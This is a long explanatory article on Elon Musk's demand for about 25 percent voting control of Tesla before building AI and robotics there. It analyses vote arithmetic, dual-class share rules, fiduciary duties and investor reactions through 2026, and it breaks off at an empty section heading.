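# Elon Musk's demand for 25 percent voting control before building AI at Tesla

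## What Musk asked for in January 2024, and what he owned

On 15 January 2024 Elon Musk, chief executive and largest shareholder of the electric-car maker Tesla, wrote on X that he was "uncomfortable growing Tesla to be a leader in AI & robotics" without about 25 percent "voting control". By this he meant the share of Tesla's votes that he can cast himself, so he was asking for a large minority. He wanted "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned." Otherwise, he wrote, "I would prefer to build products outside of Tesla." He then owned almost 13 percent of the company (Chan and Lew, 2024, *Musk wants 25% voting control of Tesla*). His demand remained an issue in every argument about his pay for the next three years.

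Musk's post was a reply in a discussion among X users about whether he still had the motivation to grow Tesla, according to Shacknews' *Elon Musk wants more voting control over Tesla*. Electrek's *Elon Musk complains about his smaller stake in Tesla* (2024) describes the usual view that his 411 million shares should be motive enough. Musk responded to this point about money by raising voting control. He wanted about a quarter of the votes and said he would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. He gave no deadline and did not name the products. EV inFocus quoted him telling the other user that Tesla was "not one start-up, but a dozen".

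### What "AI and robotics" then meant

Tesla earned most of its revenue from cars, so the phrase covered a few projects at different stages. The most advanced was driver-assistance software, which Tesla sold as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, though both were aids for a human driver. Musk described a new version on Tesla's earnings call of 24 January, according to Rev's *Tesla Q4 and full year 2023 Financial Results and Q&A Webcast Transcript* (2024). In it, neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, had replaced 330,000 lines of conventional code. Only employees and a few customers had it then. Another project was Dojo, a supercomputer for training such software. In July 2023, Musk had expected to spend more than $1 billion on it over the following year.

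Optimus, a humanoid robot, was the least finished project and the one Musk had the largest hopes for. He said on the call that its value could far exceed that of everything else at Tesla combined. When a colleague said the barrier was getting the robot to do something useful, Musk replied that it could already do some useful things. He also said Optimus ran on the same AI computer as the cars and used the same training technology. Building a robot "outside of Tesla" would therefore be less simple than the post suggests, since it would have to do without that technology or bring it from Tesla.

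Musk could already build AI outside Tesla, at xAI, a start-up he had announced in July 2023 to rival OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A week after the announcement, an analyst asked whether xAI would compete with Tesla's own AI work. Chan and Lew recalled that Musk said it would enhance the value of that work.

### Shares, votes and options

Tesla has one class of common stock, and each share carries one vote. Shareholders use those votes mostly to elect the board of directors and to decide on proposals at the annual meeting. The board appoints the chief executive, sets his pay and can dismiss him. The preliminary proxy statement for Tesla's June 2024 meeting, which describes what shareholders are voting on, listed eight directors, among them Musk and his brother Kimbal (Tesla, 2024). Directors served three-year terms, and only two seats were up for election that year. Shareholders who wanted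 a different chief executive would have had to persuade the board or change its members over more than one meeting.

Most shareholders vote by proxy, which means they instruct someone else to cast their votes at the meeting. After Musk, the largest holders in 2024 were the fund managers Vanguard, with 7.2 percent, and BlackRock, with 5.9 percent. Investment funds hold shares in so many companies that they face thousands of ballot items a year, and many buy voting recommendations from a proxy adviser. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Musk and Tesla*, which is hostile to the activist investors who seek these firms' support, traces their dominance to a 2003 ruling by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that extended to mutual funds a duty to vote their shares.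 The advisers cast no votes of their own, so their power depends on how many funds follow their recommendations.

Stock options and restricted shares, two common forms of executive pay, give the holder votes at different times. An option is a right to buy a share from the company at a fixed price, and it carries no vote until the holder exercises it by paying that price and receiving a new share. Restricted shares are actual shares that come with conditions, such as staying in the job or reaching a target, and the terms of the grant determine whether the holder can vote them before meeting those conditions. Musk's 2018 award consisted of options to buy 303,960,630 shares at $23.34 each until January 2028. By the end of 2023 Tesla had hit all the award's targets, but Musk had not exercised any of the options.

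### From 22 percent to 13

When Tesla's board made that award in early 2018, Musk owned about 22 percent of the company. The Institute for New Economic Thinking calculates that the shares he actually held had already fallen to 17.3 percent by 2021, before he sold stock to buy Twitter, the network he later renamed X. This drop came largely from dilution, because Tesla had been issuing new shares to raise money and pay staff, and his holding became a smaller fraction of the total. The Twitter purchase, the usual explanation for his smaller stake, accounts for only part of the decline.

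Musk began selling in late 2021, after asking Twitter users in a poll whether he should sell 10 percent of his stake. Electrek pointed out that he faced a very large tax bill regardless of the poll, because he had to exercise options from an older award before they expired. He sold more in 2022 to help pay the $44 billion price of Twitter. Bloomberg's *Musk Says He Needs Bigger Tesla Stake to Avoid Being Ousted* (2024) put the total at almost $40 billion, for taxes and Twitter together, while the Institute for New Economic Thinking attributed about $34 billion to Twitter alone. New shares from the older options partly offset the decline in his stake for a while, but by early 2024 it was down to 12.9 percent.

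These sales were unusual for Musk, who usually raised cash by borrowing against his Tesla shares. Borrowing let him keep the votes unless a lender seized the collateral, and in April 2024 he still had 238 million shares pledged. Electrek and the Institute for New Economic Thinking estimated that without the Twitter sales he would have had about the 25 percent he was asking for, if the 2018 options were counted.

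Whether the options do count is the reason that such different figures for his stake were in circulation. In February 2024 Quartz reported that Musk "now owns a 20.5% stake", as though he had just bought a large block. He had bought nothing. SEC rules on ownership reports count any share that a person could acquire within 60 days, and all of the 2018 options qualified. The figures in Tesla's proxy statement allow three calculations:

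| Method | Musk's shares | Total shares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares he held | 411 million | 3,189 million | 12.9% |
| Options added to his side and to the total (SEC method) | 715 million | 3,493 million | 20.5% |
| Options added to his side only | 715 million | 3,189 million | 22.4% |

The last result overstates his stake, because exercising the options would create new shares and increase the total. The middle one is a fair measure of the votes he could obtain if he kept every share. But exercising the options would trigger income tax, and Electrek estimated later in 2024 that he would end up closer to 18 percent if he sold some shares to pay it. At the meeting he could vote only the 12.9 percent.

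Tesla's stock carried one vote per share, so giving Musk more votes meant giving him more stock. To raise him from 12.9 to 25 percent with new shares alone, Tesla would have had to issue him about 515 million shares, worth about $112 billion at the mid-January share price. If he kept and exercised the 2018 options, the number of new shares needed would have fallen to about 211 million, worth about $46 billion.

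### A pay plan or a second class of shares

In other posts that week, Musk discussed how he might reach 25 percent. He called the board "great", denied any feud with it, and said the directors had proposed no new pay plan because they were waiting for a Delaware court to rule on the 2018 award. He put "compensation plan" in quotation marks because he saw the matter as "primarily about ensuring the right amount of voting influence at Tesla".

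A dual-class structure, in which one class of shares carries more votes per share than another, could have given Musk more voting control without a larger ownership stake. He wrote that he would be fine with one but had been told it was "impossible to achieve post-IPO in Delaware". An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, and Tesla's was in 2010. The Express Tribune's *Musk wants 25% voting control at Tesla before fulfilling AI goal* quoted his complaint that it was odd for Meta, the owner of Facebook, to be allowed a "crazy multi-class share structure" set up before its IPO when a company could not adopt even a reasonable one afterwards.

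Musk was nearly right that Tesla could not create a class of shares with extra votes after going public, but the obstacle is its stock exchange, not Delaware law. Delaware lets a company create classes with unequal votes before or after it goes public. Tesla trades on Nasdaq, whose Rule 5640, as quoted in Securities Law Blog's *Nasdaq And NYSE MKT Voting Rights Rules* (2019), provides that existing shareholders' voting rights "cannot be disparately reduced or restricted through any corporate action or issuance". A parallel rule at another exchange, NYSE American, lists issuing super-voting stock as an example. The policy comes from an SEC rule, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 240.19c-4*, against listing companies that took such steps. A federal court struck down that rule in 1990, and the exchanges later adopted its substance themselves.

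If Tesla had issued Musk a new class of shares with ten votes each, every other shareholder would have owned almost as much of the company as before but had much less say in it. Nasdaq's rule exists to prevent that harm. Buyers at an IPO don't suffer it, because they know the terms and can decline or pay less, which answers Musk's complaint about Meta. Because the rule is Nasdaq's, moving Tesla's legal home out of Delaware would not have removed the obstacle while the shares stayed on that exchange.

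Musk still had some ways to protect or increase his voting control, but none was convenient. Google created non-voting shares after its IPO and used them to pay staff. This protects a founder against further dilution, but it would not have raised Musk's stake from 13 percent to 25. Michael Dell took his computer company private and later relisted it with several classes of shares. The Institute for New Economic Thinking argues that Tesla could not have started with two classes because investors in 2010 would not have accepted them from a loss-making firm with $117 million in revenue. Since then, either investors have become more willing to accept unequal votes or founders have become more willing to ask for them. Adams and Ferreira (2026) found in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* that the proportion of US firms listing with unequal votes rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35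 percent in 2025. Musk's rocket company SpaceX set out a dual-class structure from the start in its 2026 IPO filing, according to Reuters' *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026).

### The explanation, and the second threat

On the call of 24 January, a small shareholder asked whether investors should worry about the post. Musk replied that he saw a path to "an artificial intelligence and robotics juggernaut of truly immense capability and power". He said he did not want to control it, but feared having so little influence by then that he could be "voted out by some random shareholder advisory firm". He named ISS, which he said he calls "ISIS", and Glass Lewis, and claimed that activists had infiltrated such firms and had "strange ideas about what should be done". He gave no example. Advisory firms cannot vote a director out themselves, but a director could certainly lose votes if many large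 funds followed a firm's recommendation.

Musk added that a dual-class structure would be "ideal". He said he was not after "additional economics" and wanted only to be a good steward of a very powerful technology. This is consistent with his posts, and in April he repeated that he wanted influence, not money, according to The Bulletin's *Tesla’s Elon Musk explains why he needs that huge new comp package* (2024). His claim is hard to test, though, because he had been told he could not have a dual-class structure, the only arrangement that would have given him votes without money. He was candid that he had "roughly picked" 25 percent as enough for strong influence while still letting other shareholders throw him out if he went "bonkers". He explained his reasoning about vote margins in a separate post.

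When asked directly about the threat earlier, Musk had explained only the condition. He returned to the threat in May 2024. By then the Delaware court had cancelled the 2018 award, and Tesla was asking shareholders to approve it again and to move the company's legal home to Texas. An X user wrote that if Musk got 25 percent of the votes, the Texas move went through and shareholders approved the pay package, "then AI & Robotics stays within Tesla". Musk replied "yes", according to VCPost's *Elon Musk Confirms Threat to Tesla Shareholders* (2024).

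A one-word reply to a stranger's sentence is weak evidence, and Musk may not have considered the phrasing carefully. Still, he had now endorsed three conditions, up from one in January. Electrek's *Elon Musk confirms his threat* also noted the verb "stay". In January Musk had spoken of where he would prefer to build products, which could mean new ones. Agreeing that AI and robotics would stay at Tesla on certain terms suggests that work already under way there, funded by shareholders, might otherwise leave.

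## What a 25 percent stake does in a vote

Musk explained the 25 percent figure in another post the same evening. He wrote that 25 percent would give him influence, but others could still override him "if twice as many shareholders vote against me vs for me". At 15 percent or lower, he wrote, the ratio "makes a takeover by dubious interests too easy". Goldman, in *Elon Musk demands another huge payday from Tesla*, thought Musk was worried about large asset managers such as Fidelity and BlackRock. *Elon Musk's latest power grab*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, identifies the dubious interests as hedge-fund activists, who buy a small part of a company and then campaign for other shareholders' votes to change its board or strategy.

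### The arithmetic of outvoting him

Musk's arithmetic is correct if "shareholders" means the votes of everyone except him. Suppose he holds a fraction s of the votes, all shareholders vote, and a simple majority decides. The other holders have 1 − s of the votes, and his opponents need more than half of the total, so they need more than 0.5 / (1 − s) of the votes that are not his. At 25 percent, that is more than 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds, so the other holders must cast more than two votes against him for every one they cast on his side.

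The table applies this formula to several stakes and adds two complications, low turnout and a rule that requires two thirds of all shares.

| Musk's stake | Share of other votes needed to defeat him, if all vote | The same, if only two thirds of the other shares vote | Share of all other shares needed to pass a two-thirds measure he opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| 15% | 59% | 63% | 78% |
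| 20% | 63% | 69% | 83% |
| 25% | 67% | 75% | 89% |
| 29% | 70% | 81% | 94% |

Musk would reach the last row if he earned the whole 2025 award. Taxes would bring him back to about 25 percent, according to *Control of Tesla Is at Stake in Vote on Elon Musk's Pay* (Ewing, 2025). In late 2026 he was near the 20 percent row. *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) put his stake at about 22 percent, and *特斯拉股东支持马斯克薪酬* (李, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's December meeting, put it at nearly a fifth.

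Nothing special happens at 25 percent. If Musk holds 15 percent, his opponents need to win the other votes by about 1.4 to 1 to defeat him. If he holds 25 percent, they need 2 to 1, which raises the share of the other votes they need by eight percentage points. Musk thought the first ratio made it too easy to outvote him and the second was about right, but that is a judgement about how much protection he should have, which arithmetic can't settle.

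Low turnout helps Musk because he can be relied on to vote his shares and other shareholders can't. If he has 25 of 100 votes and the holders of the other 75 cast only 50, a majority of the 75 votes cast is anything above 37.5. His opponents then need more than three quarters of the 50 votes cast by other shareholders, up from two thirds at full turnout. If he had 13 percent, the same fall in turnout would raise the share they need by only about four points.

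In September 2026 the SEC cleared a Tesla programme that lets small investors, who might otherwise not vote, give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends at every meeting until they cancel it. Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* that the programme has no option to vote against the board, though participants can override any single vote and can leave out mergers and contested elections. If holders of 10 percent of the shares enrolled for every matter and Musk had 20 percent, opponents of a proposal that he and the board both supported would need 71 percent of the remaining shares. But the enrolled votes follow the board's recommendation, so they would count against Musk if the directors opposed him.

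### Where two thirds of all shares must agree

A few decisions at Tesla require the votes of two thirds of all outstanding shares, so a share that nobody votes has the same effect as a vote against. A shareholder with a third of the shares could veto such a decision alone. With 25 percent, Musk would come close to a veto, since a measure he opposed would need the votes of 89 percent of all the other shares to pass.

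The two-thirds rule is much narrower than Gerut (2025) suggests in *Elon Musk wants more control of Tesla*, which describes it as covering shareholder votes in general. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper Tesla, Inc* (2025) lists it for amendments to the bylaws or charter, the company's internal rules and founding document. The shareholder proposal *Amend Article X of the Bylaws at Tesla Motors*, in the investor network PRI's database, limits it further to shareholders' changes to certain important bylaws. Directors need only a majority, so shareholders could elect new ones, who could replace Musk, without meeting the two-thirds rule. A merger with SpaceX, which both companies were exploring in late 2026, would need more than half of all outstanding shares, or about 1.98 billion votes, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

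The rule gave Musk nearly a veto over the decisions it covers when he held 13 percent. If only two thirds of the other shares vote, no measure he opposes can reach two thirds of the total, however small his stake. The rule has also helped prevent its own replacement. A proposal to replace it with a simple majority won more than half of the votes in 2020 and 54 percent in 2024, and its sponsor complained in PRI's *Proposal that Won 54% Support at 2024 Tesla Annual Meeting* that too few shares usually vote to reach the required level. Electrek (2025) noted after the November 2025 meeting that proposals of this kind had never won a supermajority. At that meeting the shareholders' version did not even get a majority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws*. The agenda for December 2026 had no proposal on the subject, so the rule still stood.

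### What the extra votes cost everyone else

Tesla's shares carry one vote each, so giving Musk more votes by issuing him new shares dilutes other holders. Suppose Tesla has 100 shares and Musk owns 13. To bring him to 25 percent, Tesla must issue him 16 more, giving him 29 of 116. The other shareholders still have their 87 shares, but their stake falls from 87 percent to 75 percent. In general, the new stock needed, as a fraction of the existing total, is (target − present stake) / (1 − target).

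Each of the other shareholders would own about 14 percent less of Tesla than before. They could still gain financially if the grant made the company at least 16 percent more valuable than it would otherwise have been, for instance by keeping Musk there, but they would have less voting power.

A 25 percent stake would also shrink over time, because Tesla pays many employees partly in stock. The Institute for New Economic Thinking observes that Musk has asked the board for more shares once or twice a decade as his stake shrank. If Tesla issued 2 percent more stock to staff each year, a 25 percent holder who received no new shares would have 20.5 percent after ten years.

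### The argument from safety

In January 2024 Musk talked mostly about takeovers, though he also mentioned being a good steward. In 2025 he tied the demand to robots. An analyst asked him in July whether he was comfortable taking Tesla in new directions with 13 percent. Musk replied that he wanted enough control to keep the company on a good course, but not so much that he couldn't be thrown out "if I go crazy". In September he defended the proposed 2025 award on X, writing that the point was "enough influence over Tesla to ensure safety if we build millions of robots", Asianet Newsable reported.

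Musk made the best-known version of this argument on the October earnings call, after ISS and Glass Lewis had advised investors to reject the award. "I just don't feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted", he said, and he called the two firms "corporate terrorists". In *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package*, Fore (2025) reports that Musk said he wanted "strong influence" over the robots, but not control. He thought a stake in the mid-20s would give him that influence while still letting shareholders fire him if he went "insane".

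Laid out as premises, his argument is roughly this:

1. Tesla will build very powerful AI and robots.
2. They will be safer if Musk is secure in his post.
3. With about 13 percent of the votes he is not secure, because proxy advisers could turn the big funds against him.
4. With about 25 percent he would be secure enough, and shareholders could still remove him if he became dangerous.

Tesla's own account of its progress partly supports the opening premise. For the December 2026 meeting, Tesla's *Building a World of Amazing Abundance* (2026) reported a robotaxi service in seven US cities and 1.74 million paying customers for its driver-assistance software. On Optimus, it reported only that the company was building a high-volume production line. The Institute for New Economic Thinking doubts that Tesla has any inherent advantage in AI or robotics beyond what it can build on its car business.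 But the argument requires only a fair chance that one company will control the software in millions of robots, and anyone alarmed by the phrase "robot army" already more or less accepts that. If that chance exists, it matters who runs the company, and it is reasonable to settle the question early.

#### Would a secure Musk be a safer one?

Musk mostly asserted this, and his supporters have filled in the reasoning. Ewing reports that they took the October remarks to mean he wanted to keep control of the robots out of the wrong hands. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, though scathing about Musk, makes a fuller case for protecting people in his position. It argues that activist investors press companies to cut staff and spend cash on buying back shares, and that even the threat of a campaign can push managers into doing so. That money is then unavailable for slow, uncertain work on new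 products. The institute's argument is about innovation, but it also applies to safety. A chief executive can more easily delay a robot for a year of further testing if angry shareholders can't replace him.

But the same votes would also protect Musk if he wanted to skip the year of testing. A larger stake makes his decisions harder to reverse, so it improves safety only if he judges safety better than the people who would overrule him. He may believe he does, but he offered no evidence for it in these statements. The institute thinks the danger to a company can come from inside as well as outside, and it points to Musk's mass layoffs at Tesla in 2024, which included the entire team behind the company's charging network.

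He also attached no safety commitment to the demand. In exchange for the votes, he could have offered outside testing of Optimus, or a committee of directors with power to stop its release. The targets that Ewing and Fore describe in the 2025 award concern products, earnings and market value. In Musk's defence, no one can set rules in advance for every decision a new technology will require, and someone has to have the final say on the decisions those rules don't cover. That is a fair reason not to rely on written commitments alone, but it hardly explains why he made none.

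#### Could proxy advisers have removed him?

Tesla has nine directors and elects three at each annual meeting, so opponents would have to win five of the six seats filled at two successive meetings to gain a majority of the board. Glass Lewis notes that calling a special meeting takes half of the votes, while acting without a meeting takes the written consent of every holder. In November 2025 investors backed a proposal to elect the whole board annually, against the directors' advice, but in December 2026 they re-elected Musk for another three years.

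A campaign would also be expensive. Gerut explains that Tesla's bylaws let investors nominate directors if they have held 3 percent of the company for three years, and that activists typically gain credibility with a board at 5 percent. She valued Musk's 13 percent at $139 billion in July 2025, which makes 3 percent worth about $32 billion and 5 percent about $53 billion. Nelson Peltz, one of the best-known activists, challenged Disney's board with a stake that peaked at about $3.5 billion.

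The usual reply is that activists don't need to own much if other shareholders vote with them. Institutions own about two thirds of Tesla, and Musk complained in October that many index funds simply vote as ISS and Glass Lewis recommend. This is his best evidence that a small stake leaves him exposed, and the 2025 vote tested it. Both firms opposed the award, but it passed with 75 percent of the vote. If every institution had voted and followed the firms' advice, it would have lost by about two to one.

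The biggest funds could not have defeated Musk by themselves. In October 2025, after the interim award had raised his stake to about 15 percent, the next 19 holders on Glass Lewis's list together held about 30 percent. If all of them had opposed him in a full turnout, they would still have needed the votes of smaller investors holding another 20 percent of the shares.

Musk's opponents have won far fewer votes than they would need to defeat him. In June 2024, 72 percent of the votes cast by holders other than Musk and his brother backed the 2018 award, leaving at most 28 percent against. In 2025 Musk could vote his own shares, and if he did, about 30 percent of the other votes went against him. With Musk holding 15 percent, his opponents would have needed roughly twice that share of the other votes to defeat him.

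However, those votes were on pay, and the second came when Tesla was worth about $1.4 trillion and its chair was warning that Musk might leave. A vote after a collapse in the share price could go very differently. Costly safety decisions might contribute to such a collapse, so the risk Musk describes is real. But he spoke of it as a present danger, when it would arise if Tesla were doing badly.

Critics add that Musk brought much of his vulnerability on himself. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the shares he sold to buy Twitter amounted to 3.5 percent of Tesla. This doesn't refute the argument, since a chief executive who causes his own vulnerability is still vulnerable. But Musk sold those votes for his own purposes, and replacing them would dilute other shareholders. The sale also suggests that he valued the votes less in 2022 than he did two years later, perhaps because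 he was counting on the 2018 options.

#### Could shareholders still remove him at 25 percent?

On paper, the other shareholders could pass a measure Musk opposed with two thirds of their votes. Ewing judges that this would be very difficult in practice. Brad Lander, then New York City's comptroller, went further and warned of a return to the "robber barons who wielded near-absolute control". That overstates what the votes alone would give Musk, because a clear majority against him could still win. But a Delaware court found that he had controlled the 2018 pay deal with a stake of less than 22 percent, partly through his ties to the directors.

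A more basic difficulty is that a larger stake would protect Musk whatever the motive for removing him. He wants it to be hard for "dubious interests" to remove him, but possible for shareholders to do so if he goes "crazy". Both attempts would need the same number of votes, so moving from 13 to 25 percent would make both equally harder. They would also look alike at the time, since he would presumably deny that he had gone crazy, and many shareholders would believe him.

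### What he chose at SpaceX

At SpaceX, his other large company, Musk could set up stronger voting control before going public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing, describes two classes of shares. Class A, the kind sold to the public, carries one vote per share. Class B carries ten, and its holders also elect a majority of the board. Before the offering, Musk held 12.3 percent of Class A and 93.6 percent of Class B, according to investingLive (2026). Together these gave him 85.1 percent of the votes and left all other shareholders with 14.9 percent.

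Removing him is harder still. Fortune (2026) described a letter in which investors objected that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or board member. He controls those shares, so even if he were to "go crazy," he could not be "thrown out" there unless he voted against himself.

One can defend the difference as fair to shareholders. Musk made his remarks about removal when discussing Tesla, where existing shareholders would have lost votes they already had, while SpaceX's new investors could read the terms before buying. But this defense doesn't address safety, because SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and so develops powerful AI as well. If the power to remove Musk is a safeguard at a company building robots, it should also be one at SpaceX. He had also called a dual-class structure "ideal" for Tesla, so he probably accepted the limit there partly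 because he couldn't get more.

A merger of Tesla and SpaceX under discussion in December 2026 would give Tesla's investors SpaceX stock, according to EconoTimes, though the two companies had not agreed on terms. Tesla's investors can now outvote Musk with about five eighths of the votes he does not hold. If the SpaceX stock they received were Class A under the existing rules, they would no longer be able to outvote him.

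## The threat to build elsewhere: legal duties and investors' reactions

Musk was Tesla's chief executive and a director when he wrote the January 2024 post. Both positions carry fiduciary duties, which required him to put the company's interests ahead of his own. The corporate opportunity doctrine, which bears directly on building products "outside of Tesla", bars directors and officers from taking for themselves a business opportunity that belongs to the company. Tesla was still a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's version of the doctrine applied.

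### When an opportunity belongs to the company

Delaware's leading case is *Guth v. Loft*, from 1939. Charles Guth was president of Loft, which made candy and ran soda fountains. He acquired most of Pepsi-Cola for himself and a family company, and used Loft's money, staff and factory to build the business. The Delaware Supreme Court made him hand the Pepsi shares to Loft. Courts now ask four questions, which the same court restated in *Broz v. Cellular Information Systems* in 1996:

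1. Could the company afford to pursue the opportunity?
2. Is it in the company's line of business, including work that its knowledge and experience equip it to do?
3. Does the company already have an interest in it, or good reason to expect it?
4. Would taking it set the executive's own interests against his duties to the company?

No single factor is decisive, and judges also consider how the opportunity arose. An executive has more freedom to pursue an offer made to him privately, and much less if he used the company's money, staff or information to do so.

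An executive who wants to pursue a business opportunity himself can protect himself by describing it fully to the board and letting directors with no stake in it decide. If they turn it down, he can usually go ahead. Delaware law also lets a company give up its claim to whole classes of opportunity in advance. But consent protects him only if the people who gave it knew the important facts and were independent of him. Tesla's directors learned that xAI existed when Musk announced it publicly, but learning of it did not amount to consent.

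Running several companies is legal, but Delaware courts don't relax a person's duties to each company because he runs others. In *Broz*, a director of one mobile-phone company bought a licence for a second company, which he owned. He won because the first company was short of money, was selling off its licences and had shown no interest in this one. Musk's position was harder because Tesla and xAI were both building AI and both needed scarce engineers and chips. He could also have a financial reason to favour a private company. If he owned half of one, he would keep 50 cents of each dollar of value he created there, compared with 13 cents at Tesla, where he owned 13 percent.

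### Applying the test to the post

Two law professors objected within a day, in Reuters' *Analysis-Musk's warning about Tesla stake raises governance questions*. Ann Lipton of Tulane University said the posts suggested that Musk was turning down profitable opportunities for Tesla because of his "personal preferences" and "redirecting them to his private companies". She called this a conflict of interest that suggested a violation of his duties. Charles Elson of the University of Delaware said it would be illegal for Musk, without Tesla's permission, to build technologies that the company had touted.

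Elson's argument is strong if the product is a humanoid robot. Tesla already had a prototype and the technology to train it, and Musk had told investors he expected a lot from the robot. If he had built a rival robot at a private company, the answers to all four questions would have counted against him. The case is less clear for a chatbot, because Tesla didn't sell one. But Musk had long called Tesla an "AI/robotics company", which counts against him here too. Craig Irwin, an analyst at Roth MKM, disputed that description and told ABC News that Tesla had "not much" of either. If a court agreed with Irwin, Tesla's claim to AI in general would be weaker, though its claim to Optimus would probably survive.

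Musk took nothing from Tesla by writing the post, in which he stated a preference and named no product. Lipton's charge therefore depends on what Musk was already doing at xAI, and Elson's depends on what Musk did later.

### Where bargaining ends

On one view, Musk's post was an opening offer in a negotiation. Executives often bargain over their terms, and most demands for a raise carry an implied threat to leave. Musk was free to resign if he disliked his terms at Tesla. Unless a contract forbade it, he could then have started a robot company the next day, as long as he did not take Tesla's trade secrets and was not quitting to seize a deal he had found for Tesla. He also made his demand in public, where shareholders could judge it.

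This is a good defence of a threat to quit, but Musk said he would prefer to build elsewhere, not that he would quit, and he was already running both xAI and Tesla. An executive may ask for more votes and leave if he doesn't get them. Bargaining becomes diversion if he stays in office and moves the company's projects, staff or equipment to a business of his own without independent consent. He is then asking shareholders to give him more votes in return for something he already owes them.

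The doctrine gave Tesla little protection if Musk stayed but neglected its AI work. Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management thought that if Musk did not get what he wanted, he would "sit back" and let the AI and robotics projects die. Deliberately holding back Optimus to punish shareholders would also breach his duties, but judges rarely second-guess which projects a chief executive pursues, and a plaintiff would have to prove his motive. Although a court can make an executive hand over a business he took, as one did with Pepsi, it can't make him work hard on Optimus.

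### How investors read it

Investors who were optimistic about Tesla mostly wanted the board to make a deal with Musk. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush told clients that separate AI projects would be "a big negative for the Tesla story", and thought the two sides could agree on pay in as little as three months. Gary Black of the Future Fund also called for a new pay plan. Munster's prediction also suggested a deal, since a company that can't replace its chief executive or compel his effort has little choice but to keep him happy.

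Analysts differed on how seriously to take the threat. Garrett Nelson of CFRA Research called the demand "posturing" ahead of the Delaware ruling on the 2018 award, and an attempt to recover votes Musk had lost by selling shares to buy Twitter. Ryan Brinkman of J.P. Morgan took the post more seriously, saying it raised the odds that Musk would leave as chief executive, or at least that Tesla would dilute other shareholders by giving him shares. He thought Musk might have gone public to pressure the board. Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research, who expected Tesla's shares to fall, said Musk was "holding the company hostage" and looking for a pretext to leave.

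Tesla's shares rose about half a percent, to $219.91, which would be surprising if investors had seen a serious new danger. Reuters Breakingviews' *Elon Musk’s losing streak is heading for Tesla* (2024) estimated that issuing Musk enough stock to reach 25 percent would cut the share price by about 14 percent. If so, a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of such a grant should have lowered the price by about 1.4 percent. Investors may have agreed with Nelson, or they may have thought that keeping Musk was worth the dilution. One day's trading also reflects other news, so the price change isn't enough to tell which.

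According to the column, the high price of the shares posed a greater danger. Tesla traded at nearly 60 times its expected earnings, about twice the multiple of the chipmaker Nvidia, because investors were paying for AI and robots that did not yet earn much. If Musk took that work elsewhere, they would have less reason to pay so much.

By March, analysts were treating the threat as a practical problem for the board. A Wedbush note of 31 January, the day after the court cancelled the 2018 award, suggested a new plan that would take Musk directly to 25 percent. According to a Wells Fargo note of 13 March, Tesla could either let AI go outside the company, which "virtually zaps the tech premium" in its share price, or raise Musk's stake and dilute other shareholders.

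### Voting under the threat

The board instead asked shareholders to approve the 2018 award again. A week before the June 2024 vote, Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School and Robert Jackson of New York University, a former SEC commissioner, argued that the result would not reveal what shareholders wanted. Both had been experts for the plaintiff in the Delaware case against the award, so they were not neutral, but their argument doesn't depend on trusting them. Bebchuk and Jackson reasoned roughly as follows:

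1. Musk had threatened to build AI outside Tesla.
2. Investors had reason to think this would hurt the value of their shares, as the Wedbush and Wells Fargo notes showed.
3. Restoring the award would give him a larger stake, and so might make him less likely to carry out the threat.
4. A shareholder who would otherwise oppose the award could therefore rationally vote for it.
5. A count of the votes can't separate such shareholders from those who thought the award was good in itself.

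The third step is the weakest. The award would have brought Musk to about 20 percent, not 25, and he had not promised to keep AI at Tesla in return. But a voter only had to believe that approving the award would make him less likely to build elsewhere, and Musk encouraged that belief with his one-word reply on X in May.

The argument shows that the threat could have distorted the vote, but not by how much. Support among holders other than the Musk brothers was 72 percent, so the threat would have had to sway about three in ten of those supporters to account for the majority, and nobody has measured how many it did.

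A defender of the vote could also say that every decision on an executive's pay involves some fear of losing him, and that shareholders who pay a chief executive to stay are expressing a real preference, given the choices they have. That is right if he would otherwise resign. It is much less convincing if he would otherwise stay and take Tesla's projects elsewhere, because shareholders should not have to pay him to keep him from breaching his duty. Bebchuk and Jackson's case therefore depends on the claim that the work belonged to Tesla.

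They wanted the board to persuade Musk to withdraw the threat or else tell shareholders how it would respond if he carried it out. By their account, the board did neither before the vote. They described the 2024 proxy statement as "completely silent" on the threat, so investors could not tell whether it was the reason for the proposal.

### The board's own warning in 2025

The next year, the board's main argument for the 2025 award was that Tesla might otherwise lose Musk. Robyn Denholm, Tesla's chair, wrote to shareholders on 27 October 2025, shortly before they voted on it. She opened her letter, in Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025), by asking whether they wanted "to retain Elon as Tesla’s CEO". She warned that without a fair plan there was a risk "that he gives up his executive position", and that Tesla could then "lose significant value" because investors might value it as only a car company.

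Denholm's letter described voting influence as what Musk "values most". On CNBC the same day, she said the directors would have given him the votes without the pay if they had found a way. When an interviewer asked whether Tesla would be worth half as much without him, she said it was hard to tell, but that the share price definitely included a premium for him.

So shareholders in 2025 knew about a risk that the 2024 proxy statement had reportedly left out. Disclosure did not remove the pressure on holders who disliked the award to vote for it, and the board was now adding to that pressure. In the board's favour, it warned of a resignation, which Musk had every right to threaten, and the award tied his reward to years of further service. But the board did not say in its letter what it would do if he remained chief executive and built AI elsewhere, although xAI was by then a large company.

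### Chips, staff and data

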